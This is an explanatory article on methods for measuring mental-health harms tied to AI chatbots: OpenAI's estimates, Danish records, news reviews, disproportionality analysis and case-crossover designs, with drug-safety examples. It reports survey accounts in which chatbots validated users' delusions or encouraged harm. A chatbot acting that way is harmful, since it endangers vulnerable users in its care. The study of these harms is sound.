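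Nobody has yet published such a comparison for psychosis or suicide in a large population. Shah and Morrin, who treated the London man with mania, conclude that population studies that follow people over time are needed to learn how often these harms occur. Calculating a rate for psychiatric patients would also require knowing how many of them use chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic, notes that estimates of such use in clinical populations are largely absent.

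### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates based on conversations that outside researchers cannot see. About 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The same person can appear in both groups.

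OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asking outside clinicians to review the guides, and using a detection system to flag matching conversations. The company explains that a system sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some people by mistake, as medical tests for rare diseases do. Because these conversations are so rare, mistaken flags can easily outnumber correct ones.

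In an invented example, 300 of every million users are psychotic or manic in a given week, and the system detects 200 of them. It also wrongly flags only one in 2,000 of the others, which adds another 500. That makes 700 people flagged, or 0.07%, and five out of seven are false alarms. A company can correct for false alarms if it knows how common they are, but OpenAI did not give its system's error rates in the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 0.07% were ill. OpenAI also warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods and its users changed.

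These small percentages represent a great many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, published in February 2026, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. For 900 million users, 0.15% is 1.35 million people and 0.07% is 630,000. These estimates are doubtful because the update gave no new percentages, and both the model and its users had changed since the old ones were measured. Applying the old percentages to 1.2 billion users is even more doubtful. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would overstate the yearly one, because many of the same people will appear week after week.

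Even if the estimates are accurate, they measure only what people say to ChatGPT, and someone who tells it about a suicide plan may have made the plan before opening the app. The 0.15% figure would be the same whether ChatGPT had talked all of these people out of their plans or made all of them worse. It also excludes anyone who came to harm without mentioning a plan to ChatGPT.

A comparison with the general population does not help much either. About 1 person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, more than four times the share of users whom OpenAI flagged for possible psychosis or mania in one week (0.07%). The flagged share is probably lower because most people with schizophrenia are not in an acute crisis in any given week, and many who are don't discuss it with a chatbot, so the gap is not good evidence that ChatGPT protects people from psychosis. The flagged share is also well over a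 hundred times the weekly rate of new psychotic illness. This does not indicate an epidemic, because the flagged users include people who have been ill for years, and OpenAI's guides also cover milder signs such as isolated delusions.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. If such replies had been causing many crises, users should have had fewer crises after the update. But the company reported only on the replies, and it would have needed hospital or death records to find out whether crises had become less common.

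### A search of Danish psychiatric records

According to Aarhus University's *New research*, a team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the hospital notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings such as "ChatJPT" and "chatboot". The search found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Two of the researchers read these notes independently, discussed their disagreements, and agreed on 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have had harmful consequences. The most common possible harm was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The team also found patients who used chatbots in ways that may have been constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

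This study avoids one weakness of news stories and lawsuits because the researchers began with everyone in a health service, rather than with people who blamed a chatbot and went to a journalist or lawyer.

Aarhus University stresses that the study of the 38 cases does not document a direct causal relationship. The researchers read short notes that staff had written about what patients told them. If staff wrote that a patient's delusions grew while he was using ChatGPT, nobody can tell from that note how the delusions would have developed if he had not used it. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, puts the cases at less than 0.1% of the service's patients, but goes beyond the study by describing them as cases in which chatbot use caused harm.

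The second part is correct as arithmetic, because 38 out of 54,000 is 0.07%. But it is not the risk of using a chatbot, as most of the 54,000 may never have used one. If the denominator is instead the 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot, the share rises to 30%. That is not the risk either, because staff have more reason to write about a chatbot when something has gone wrong. The right denominator is the number of patients who used chatbots, and nobody counted them. (It is pure chance that OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania is also 0.07%. OpenAI counted users in one week, while the Danish notes cover almost three years.)

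The numerator is uncertain too. Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" because the team could find only what staff had written down. Staff surely missed some cases, but they will also have missed patients whom a chatbot helped, and some of the 38 may have got worse for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The number of relevant notes rose over time, and Østergaard thinks part of the rise came from greater awareness among staff. Growing use of chatbots would also produce more notes, even if the risk to each user stayed the same.

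The team's expectations may also have influenced the findings. Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review about patients' use of language models. He now says that the new study supports his hypothesis. The people who decided whether a note described harm presumably knew the hypothesis. They could have tested how much this affected their judgments by having outsiders read the same notes with every mention of a chatbot replaced by, say, "the internet".

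Østergaard also argues that doctors already know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is reasonable as advice to be careful, since the possible harm is serious and asking a patient about chatbots takes little effort, but the records alone would not justify it as an estimate of risk. The records also cannot show whether chatbots make healthy people ill, because every patient in them was already receiving psychiatric care.

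### Thirty-six cases in 71 news articles

In news coverage, by contrast, most of the people die. Chung and colleagues searched Google News in English and French, screened 214 articles, and kept 71 that described a specific person whose mental health had collapsed around the time of using a chatbot. These articles cover 36 cases, and all of them appeared between mid-September 2025 and mid-January 2026, although the search went back to November 2022.

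The team could fully code the outcome in 61 articles. Of these, 35 were about a suicide and 12 about a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The outcome was a death of any kind in 19 of the 21 coded articles about minors and 17 of the 35 about working-age adults.

These figures count articles, although the review's abstract calls them cases, so a case that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. Suppose one suicide led to 20 articles and 15 hospital stays led to one article each. Suicide would account for 20 of the 35 articles, or 57%, the same share that Chung and colleagues report, but for only one of the 16 people. The real data are unlikely to be so lopsided, and somebody could recount them by person, since the team gave each case its own identifier and published the full dataset. Until then, we can't tell from the review what proportion of the 36 people died.

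The articles contain little that would help an assessor judge causation. Only one was based on police or medical documents, while 34 of the 61 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, 8 on relatives' accounts and 7 on legal filings. More than half of the 71 gave no definite information on whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only four included any other explanation for what happened. An assessor using the Naranjo scale would have to answer "do not know" to most of its questions.

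Journalists chose their words more carefully. They wrote that the chatbot had "allegedly" done harm in 33 of the 61 articles, "contributed to" the harm in 14, and "caused" it in 5. But "allegedly" protects a newspaper from being sued and doesn't indicate how likely the allegation is to be true. Of the 61 articles, 45 still gave the AI system's behaviour as the main explanation.

In 20 of these articles, the harm came within 48 hours of using the chatbot. This is weak evidence when the person used a chatbot every day, because any harm would then fall within 48 hours of use. The timing is informative only if the harm soon followed something unusual, such as the first all-night conversation or a sudden change in the chatbot's replies.

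Chung and colleagues state that their review has no denominator and can't establish causation, yet they conclude that severe outcomes linked to chatbots "appear rare". News stories can't show whether such outcomes are rare or common. The review's 36 cases are few next to a billion users, but they include only those that reporters found and the search then picked up.

### How selection inflates and hides harm

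A case of chatbot-related harm becomes public only if the person harmed or a relative notices the chatbot use, someone thinks it relevant, someone tells a doctor, lawyer or journalist, and that professional writes about it. If half the cases that reach each of these four steps pass it, one case in 16 becomes public. Reiter points out that most people have never heard of the websites that collect chatbot incidents.

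Some cases are also much more likely than others to go through these steps. A death, for example, leads relatives to search a phone. A teenager with no psychiatric history makes a better news story than a man with schizophrenia who has relapsed for the fourth time. The man's doctors also have an obvious explanation for his relapse and may never ask about chatbots. If people with severe mental illness are most at risk, as Østergaard believes, the news is likely to miss many of the people whom chatbots harm most. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that even patients who admit to using a chatbot may not say what they told it.

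Some kinds of harm rarely look as though a chatbot caused them. If a conversation persuades someone with depression to put off seeing a doctor for two months, the medical record will show a depressed person who came late. A psychosis that a chatbot brings on a few months early will be recorded as an ordinary first episode.

Selection can also make chatbots look more harmful than they are. Collections of chatbot cases include only people who used a chatbot, so the fact that they all did is not evidence that chatbots contributed to the harm. Coincidental cases are included too, especially when the chat log contains an upsetting passage. Publicity then brings in more reports, a distortion that drug safety specialists call notoriety bias.

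The published cases can be a small fraction of all cases even if the press has created a panic, though people often treat these as opposing theories. The following invented figures for one country and one year show how both can be true.

| What happened to the user | Number of people | Share that becomes public | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harm to which the chatbot contributed | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
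| Severe harm to which the chatbot contributed | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Severe harm to which the chatbot did not contribute | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |

The chatbot made no difference in 50 of the 80 cases the public sees, so a sceptic who calls most of the stories coincidences is right. A campaigner who says that nearly all of the harm is hidden is also right, because the chatbot contributed to harm in 10,100 people and the public hears about only 30 of them. The public cases also make the harm look more severe than it usually is, since 70 of the 80 are severe while 99% of the real harm is mild.

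Multiplying the number of reports to account for unreported cases, as drug safety researchers sometimes do, would overstate the harm in this example. Only 30 of the 10,100 real harms became public, so a researcher who knew this might multiply by about 337. Multiplying all 80 cases by that number gives nearly 27,000, because it inflates the 50 coincidences along with the real harms. To get the right answer, the researcher would first have to know which of the 80 were coincidences.

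## Disproportionality analysis of harm reports

Drug regulators also often lack a denominator, the number of people who took a drug. Disproportionality analysis doesn't need one because it compares reports with other reports. If suicidal thoughts make up 30% of the reports about one drug and 5% of the reports about a similar one, that difference needs explaining, however many people took either drug. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a first screen, after which experts have to read the reports themselves.

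### The two-by-two table

The analyst sorts reports into four groups by whether they name the product and whether they describe the outcome. In *Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments*, Moore, Furberg and colleagues (2011) did this for the smoking cessation drug varenicline, using reports of serious events sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They compared varenicline with nicotine replacement products such as patches.

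| | Suicidal behaviour or depression | All other serious events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | a = 2,925 | b = 6,650 | 9,575 |
| Nicotine replacement | c = 95 | d = 1,822 | 1,917 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the outcome's share of reports for one product by its share for the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 30.5% / 5.0% = 6.2

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

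ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc = 8.4

The two are almost equal when the outcome is a small share of reports, but the ROR is further from 1 when the outcome is common, as it is here. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) gives the usual formula for the 95% confidence interval:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

The interval for varenicline runs from 6.8 to 10.4. Its width depends mostly on the smallest of the four counts, the 95 nicotine reports. The interval accounts only for chance, so a large database can give a precise ratio that is badly biased.

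Because the method compares shares of reports, the ratio can also change when the harm does not. If 5,000 more varenicline users had reported some unrelated serious event, the ROR would have dropped from 8.4 to 4.8. Thousands of complaints about wrong answers could likewise make a chatbot look safe.

### Small counts and the usual thresholds

The information component (IC) compares the number of reports with the number one would expect if the outcome made up the same share of reports for this product as in the whole database:

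IC = log₂(observed / expected), where expected = (a + b)(a + c) / (a + b + c + d)

*Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. The World Health Organization's database held about 36.2 million reports, of which 30,527 concerned semaglutide and 77,266 concerned suicidal thoughts. The expected number of reports concerning both was therefore 65, but the actual number was 94, which gives an IC of 0.53. An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, and 1 means twice as many.

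Such ratios are unstable when there are very few reports. A single report where 0.01 was expected gives a ratio of 100, the same as 100 reports where one was expected, although the single report may be a fluke. Bayesian measures therefore shrink ratios based on few reports towards "no difference". One simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count. The ratio for the single report then falls from 100 to about 3, while the ratio for the 100 reports falls only to 67. The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) instead uses all the product-event pairs in the database to estimate how strongly to shrink the ratios.

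The instability is a practical problem. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* found an ROR of 18.1 for completed suicide with liraglutide, a drug similar to semaglutide, in the American database, but warned that this estimate was based on very few cases. Schoretsanitis and colleagues got 0.18 from 19 cases in the WHO database.

Cutroneo and colleagues list the thresholds that analysts use most often:

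| Measure | Usual threshold |
|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and a chi-squared statistic (a test against chance) of at least 4 |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 reports (some analysts require 5) |
| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 |
| EBGM | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 |

These thresholds are conventions, and analysts change them to suit the database. The rhabdomyolysis study, for instance, required more than 100 reports. Cutroneo and colleagues call a result that crosses a threshold a "signal of disproportionate reporting", to distinguish it from a signal, which also needs a clinical review of the reports. When an analyst tests thousands of pairs, some will cross a threshold by chance.

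### The Human Line Project survey

The largest published set of self-submitted chatbot accounts comes from the Human Line Project support group. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed responses to a form on the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Of the 237 responses, they dropped 52 that were duplicates, empty or too short on detail, which left 95 first-hand accounts from users and 90 second-hand accounts, mostly from relatives and partners. Two clinicians coded each account, and a third rater settled disagreements.

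The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. More than half of all accounts mentioned isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breakdown, and a fifth mentioned a hospital admission. Four second-hand accounts described a death by suicide. Only three accounts described a chatbot challenging a belief, but people filling in a form about harm have little reason to mention that. Morrin and colleagues present the results as preliminary signal detection and make no claim about cause or prevalence.

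Before settling their differences, the raters agreed perfectly on deaths by suicide (kappa 1.00) and well on loss of sleep (0.80). They agreed moderately on whether delusions were present (0.52) and poorly on whether this was the person's first mental illness (0.35), which is needed to distinguish an illness that began during chatbot use from an existing one that got worse. Disagreement on either question would also affect a disproportionality analysis, because the table's counts depend on which accounts the raters think describe the outcome.

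Users and their relatives gave very different accounts:

| Feature | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who lack insight may not recognise their own delusions, and that relatives may report more severe cases. The forms probably mattered too. The one for relatives included direct questions about whether the person had become isolated and had said that the AI was conscious, but none about earlier diagnoses. A reader who saw only the second-hand accounts might take the missing diagnoses as evidence that chatbots mostly harm people with no psychiatric history.

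### A signal that comes from who reports

The survey also recorded which chatbot people used. ChatGPT appears in 71 of the 90 second-hand accounts and 55 of the 95 first-hand ones.

| | Second-hand | First-hand |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71 | 55 |
| No mention of ChatGPT | 19 | 40 |

Morrin and colleagues did not calculate a ratio from these counts. The formula above gives an odds ratio of (71 × 40) / (19 × 55), or 2.7, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 5.2. This meets the ROR threshold, although the PRR of 1.8 is below the threshold of 2. But the "outcome" here is only that someone other than the user filled in the form. One possible reason for the high ratio is that relatives know the name ChatGPT better than its competitors' names.

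A difference in who reports can look like a difference in harm. Suppose that whether an account mentioned isolation depended only on who filled in the form, with 84.4% of second-hand and 30.5% of first-hand accounts mentioning it whatever the product. Isolation would then appear in about 61% of ChatGPT accounts and 48% of the others, an ROR of 1.7. With 185 accounts, the interval would run from 0.9 to 3.2, which is not a signal. Ten times as many accounts in the same proportions would narrow the interval to between 1.4 and 2.1 without correcting the error, and ChatGPT would have a signal for isolation even though the choice of product made no difference.

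The pattern is reversed for Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. It appears in 13 first-hand accounts but only two second-hand ones, so the same bias could make it look safer on any outcome that relatives notice more than users do. Analysts can reduce this bias by comparing products within each kind of reporter, if the database records who reported.

### Publicity, masking and duplicates

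*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* notes that regulators' actions, like news coverage and lawsuits, can change how often people report. The resulting notoriety bias can also spread to similar products. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug. After it was withdrawn, people reported more muscle damage with other statins too.

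In an invented example, 20 of a database's 200 reports about ChatGPT describe psychosis, as do 10 of its 100 reports about other chatbots, so the ROR is 1. A newspaper series about ChatGPT then prompts 40 more reports of psychosis with ChatGPT and five more with the others. The ROR rises to 2.0, and its confidence interval starts just above 1. Analysts can check for this effect by recalculating the ratio for each month, because a ratio that was already high before the publicity is harder to dismiss.

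Masking works in the other direction. If one product dominates the comparison group and has many reports of an outcome, that outcome looks ordinary for other products. Suppose delusions appear in 600 of 1,000 reports about ChatGPT, 40 of 200 about various other chatbots, and 20 of 40 about a small companion app. The app's PRR is 0.9 when it is compared with all the other chatbots, but 2.5 when ChatGPT is excluded.

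*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* had a similar imbalance, with methylphenidate making up 51.3% of its comparison pool. The study repeated its analysis with a much wider pool to check whether this had hidden a signal for methylphenidate, and found no strong signal. It also notes that serious masking is uncommon in large databases. This offers little reassurance about chatbots, because the databases of chatbot reports are small and ChatGPT is involved in 68% of the Human Line Project accounts.

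Duplicate reports raise the counts and narrow the confidence interval, so a result looks larger and more certain. For this reason, Moore, Furberg and colleagues left out reports explicitly linked to legal claims. The problem can be severe in chatbot data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) removed duplicates and composite stories from 12 matching entries about chatbots and self-harm in 2025, which left three individual cases.

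### Choosing what to compare with

The choice of comparison products can create or remove a signal. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of esketamine, a nasal spray for treatment-resistant depression. Compared with all drugs, esketamine had an ROR of 24 for suicidal thoughts and 5.8 for completed suicide. Compared with venlafaxine, another antidepressant, the signal for suicidal thoughts remained but the one for completed suicide disappeared. People who take esketamine are often already at high risk of suicide, a problem epidemiologists call confounding by indication.

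Schoretsanitis and colleagues found a larger signal for semaglutide when they compared it with similar drugs. Its ROR for suicidal thoughts was 1.45 against all drugs, but between 3.9 and 5.6 against three other drugs for diabetes or obesity. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation*, which used European reports of suicidal events, found an ROR for semaglutide of 2.05 against dulaglutide and 0.51 against liraglutide, both drugs of the same class.

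Choosing a comparison group is harder still for chatbots. In a database that also covers self-driving cars and face recognition, any chatbot would have a very high ratio for delusions, because reports about those other systems rarely involve delusions. If an analyst compares chatbots only with one another, a harm that they all cause equally often gives each a ratio of 1, so the analysis misses it. A companion app would also look worse than a coding assistant if lonely people prefer companion apps, even if neither affects anyone's health.

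Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using disproportionality analysis to compare the safety of individual drugs, because nobody knows how many people took each drug or what share of harms went unreported. Ranking chatbots by how dangerous they are, based on reporting ratios, would have the same weakness.

### What a chatbot version would need

Nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of chatbot harms. Analysts would need a database that accepts complaints of every kind, because they need ordinary complaints for comparison. The Human Line Project's form asks only about harm, so it cannot provide that comparison. Analysts would also need consistent outcome terms and product names, and a way to identify duplicate reports of the same case. Researchers have not yet settled how to define the outcomes. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health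 Chatbots*, a review of studies of such chatbots, found that none of the studies explicitly defined an adverse event.

Some collections of AI incidents are now large enough for disproportionality analysis, but other obstacles remain. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, analysts have applied the method to databases of as few as 500 reports, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gathered 1,331 AI incidents involving children. But 1,143 of those incidents came from the OECD's news-based monitor, and the study reports only counts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) concludes that finding patterns across many incidents requires a common classification and reporting system.

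The closest substitute is an attempt to calculate incident rates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines entries from the crowdsourced AI Incident Database with estimates of how much people use each kind of system. It corrects for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from bursts of attention. The correction for attention could go too far, because a real increase in harm would also make people search. Without any such correction, however, growing attention can look like growing harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that public interest in AI produces more incident reports just as use is growing, which creates a false link between use and incidents.

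Even with a well-built database, disproportionality analysis would suit some harms better than others. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, it works best for rare events that are strongly attributable to drugs, while health records are better for events that are already common. Psychosis and suicide are already common, so a more promising target might be a rare harm such as bromide poisoning after dietary advice, where even three reports about one product would deserve attention.

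### How often signals turn out to be right

Researchers seldom test published signals properly. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for follow-up studies of 56 newly suspected reactions to 24 drugs. No study they found confirmed a signal, and one found no association. Most of the 56 suspected reactions therefore remain neither confirmed nor refuted.

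Loke and colleagues also describe two attempts to check reporting ratios against better evidence. One compared the ratios for 125 adverse effects of six drugs with results from systematic reviews and found only a weak correlation. The other found a significant correlation with observational studies, but it looked at 15 drug reactions that regulators had already accepted as real.

Psychiatric signals are especially relevant to chatbots because the suspected harm is often a symptom of the problem that led people to use the product. Regulators have tested three well-known psychiatric signals in large trials.

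### Varenicline and the EAGLES trial

Varenicline went on sale in the United States in 2006. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* calculates that suicidal behaviour first crossed the ROR and PRR thresholds in the last quarter of 2007, the same quarter the FDA issued its first advisory. In 2009 the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

The ROR of 8.4 that Moore, Furberg and colleagues reported for varenicline in 2011 is far above any threshold, and they tried hard to rule out other explanations. The ratio stayed about the same when they excluded people taking other drugs with suicide warnings. They also compared headache and pain, which should not have differed between the smoking treatments, and found no significant difference. They concluded that varenicline was unsuitable as a first-choice treatment for quitting smoking.

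The headache check shows that varenicline users did not report everything more often. But the data ran to September 2010, almost three years after the first advisory, and the check could not detect the effect of a warning about suicide, which would encourage reports of suicidal behaviour without affecting reports of headaches.

The FDA required the manufacturers to run a trial, EAGLES, whose results appeared in *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016). Researchers randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion (an antidepressant also used to stop smoking), a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks. About half had a psychiatric disorder. The table shows how many participants had a moderate or severe psychiatric adverse event.

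| | Varenicline | Placebo | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric disorder | 1.3% | 2.4% | −1.28 (−2.40 to −0.15) |
| Psychiatric disorder | 6.5% | 4.9% | +1.59 (−0.42 to +3.59) |

The trial did not confirm the signal in people without a psychiatric disorder. A small increase in risk remains possible in people with one, and the trial excluded anyone whose condition was unstable or whom the investigators considered at high risk of suicidal behaviour. It was also too small to measure deaths by suicide. When the FDA (2016) removed the boxed warning, it said the risk was lower than it had suspected but still present, especially in people with a history of mental illness. Later, *Nicotine receptor partial agonists for smoking cessation* pooled 22 studies and found a relative risk of 0.89 for serious psychiatric events, with an interval from 0.61 to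 1.29.

The false alarm probably did some harm. Varenicline was the most effective treatment in EAGLES, and Anthenelli and colleagues write that fear of side effects was one reason smokers and their doctors avoided such drugs.

### Weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts

In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency began reviewing the GLP-1 receptor agonists semaglutide and liraglutide after case reports of suicidal thoughts. The FDA had received 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour with these or similar medicines since 2010, according to a Reuters count in KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*.

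Schoretsanitis and colleagues then found a statistical signal for semaglutide and suicidal thoughts, which they said needed urgent clarification. The ROR was 4.45 among reports that also mentioned an antidepressant and 1.28 among the rest, where the IC no longer crossed its threshold. They suggest that people with anxiety or depression may be more vulnerable to the drug, but the same pattern could arise if depressed people have suicidal thoughts more often whatever else they take. The ROR for completed suicide was 0.10, but this is not evidence that semaglutide protects against suicide, because people may just report such deaths less often for this drug.

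EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024) reported that the evidence did not support a causal link. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) reached the same conclusion and asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the weight-loss versions of these drugs. Its pooled analysis of 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients found no increased risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or of psychosis.

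The FDA also followed 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes medicine. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it found no higher risk of deliberate self-harm among GLP-1 users. Yet semaglutide's reporting ratio for suicidal thoughts had been 5.6 compared with dapagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor. The outcomes are not identical, but the contrast shows how far a reporting ratio can be from a difference in risk.

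### Antidepressants in young people

The warning that antidepressants increase the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people has held up, but placebo-controlled trials established it, not reports from doctors and patients. Omachonu and colleagues recount that the FDA pooled 24 such trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, a relative risk of 1.95 (1.28 to 2.98). No participant died by suicide. The FDA ordered a boxed warning in October 2004. Depression itself causes suicidal thoughts, so reports alone could not have separated the drugs' effect from that of the illness.

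The effect of antidepressants depends on age. *Emulating a randomized clinical trial with real-world data* cites a second analysis, of 372 trials in adults. The odds ratio was 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) at ages 18 to 24, while the risk was lower with antidepressants at 25 and older. A reporting ratio that combined all ages could have hidden both effects.

The debate is now mostly about what the finding means for treatment. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, argue that the evidence suggests antidepressants have a protective effect in adults and do not increase completed suicide among the young. That is compatible with the trials, which found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour but were far too small to measure deaths. In October 2026 the British regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced new and updated patient information after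 a major review. Marshall (2026) reports in *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* that the plans include a card warning patients about suicidal behaviour.

Even this well-supported finding leaves individual cases uncertain. If a teenager becomes suicidal soon after starting an antidepressant, a relative risk of 1.95 gives a probability of causation of at least 49%, provided that the teenager resembles those in the trials. No such trial result exists for chatbots, and a reporting ratio cannot substitute for one.

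## Case-crossover and other within-person designs

Reporting ratios are hard to interpret partly because the people who use one product differ from the people who use another. Within-person designs instead compare what a person did just before the harm with what the same person did at other times. They need data only on people who came to harm, so a researcher can use them without knowing how many people use chatbots.

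### The night before and a night the week before

The epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure introduced the case-crossover design in 1991. It starts with people who have had a sudden event, such as a heart attack. For each person, the researcher checks for the exposure in a hazard window just before the event and in one or more earlier control windows. *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover design* (Shahn, Hernán and Robins, 2022) uses a study of exercise as its example. In the paper's simplified version, heart attack patients report whether they exercised in the hour before the attack and in the same hour the day before. The original study estimated that the risk of a heart attack was 5.9 times as high in the hour after vigorous exercise.

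Researchers could do the same for chatbots. In an invented example, 100 people have attempted suicide, and the exposure is at least two hours of conversation with a chatbot after midnight. The hazard window is the night before the attempt, and the control window is the same night a week earlier.

| | Long session in control window | No long session in control window |
|---|---|---|
| Long session in hazard window | 20 | 30 |
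| No long session in hazard window | 10 | 40 |

Sixty people did the same thing on both nights, so they don't help. The odds ratio comes from the other 40:

odds ratio = exposed only in hazard window / exposed only in control window = 30 / 10 = 3

With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 6.1.

A person's genes, childhood and psychiatric history are the same on both nights, so they can't explain the difference, even if the researcher knows nothing about them. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of these designs, notes that the question has traditionally been "why now" instead of "why me". The design can therefore detect a chatbot that brings a crisis forward by a few days, but it can't show whether the person would have had a crisis later anyway.

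A case-crossover study doesn't give the absolute risk either. If 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, a late night that tripled the risk for one day would add about one episode per 730,000 such nights. It would add more among people who were already vulnerable.

Shahn and colleagues list the usual conditions for a valid result. The event must start abruptly, and the effect of the exposure must fade quickly and be about the same for everyone. The exposure must not be growing more or less common, and no unmeasured factor that changes over time may affect both the exposure and the event. They conclude that the design is better for testing whether an effect exists than for measuring its size.

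### When the illness causes the late nights

For chatbots, the condition about factors that change over time is the most doubtful. Suppose hospitals admitted 100 people with a first manic episode, and chatbots had no effect on any of them. Normally, 10 would have had a long session only on the later night and 10 only on the earlier one. But mania often begins with sleeplessness, so 20 more people, who would normally have been asleep, spent the night before admission talking to a chatbot. The counts are again 30 and 10, and the odds ratio is again 3, even though the mania caused the extra sessions.

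People in crisis turn to chatbots, which makes it harder to tell whether chatbot use contributed to the crisis. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), which combines Reddit posts with a survey, notes that acute episodes occur in the same general-purpose systems that people use for everyday emotional support. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* adds that compulsive use and disrupted sleep may come before a marked deterioration. *An Association between Initiation of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Suicide*, which applied the case-crossover design to Swedish registers, faced a similar difficulty, since people often start an antidepressant because they feel worse.

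Researchers could record how people slept and compare only nights with similar sleep. But Bots and colleagues warn against adjusting for a factor that may be a step between the exposure and the harm, as lost sleep may have been for Aquilina's 13-year-old patient.

### When everyone is using chatbots more

The control window usually comes before the hazard window, so a general rise in chatbot use also raises the odds ratio. The case-time-control design, which *Evaluation of the risk of cardiovascular events with clarithromycin* attributes to Suissa, measures this rise in people who did not have the event. In the suicide example, the researcher would match each person with someone of the same age and sex who had not attempted suicide, and look at the same two nights. If 15 of these controls had a long session only on the later night and 10 only on the earlier one, their odds ratio is 1.5. Dividing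 the cases' odds ratio of 3 by 1.5 gives an adjusted odds ratio of 2.

This works only if use would have risen equally in both groups. Bots and colleagues note that people who have the event may be sicker and so more likely to be taking a medicine beforehand. *Medication safety research by observational study design* describes a variant that uses future cases as controls, so somebody who attempted suicide in September could be a control for somebody who did so in March. The two are probably more alike, but the September patient was not yet in crisis in March, so the variant doesn't correct for late nights that the crisis caused.

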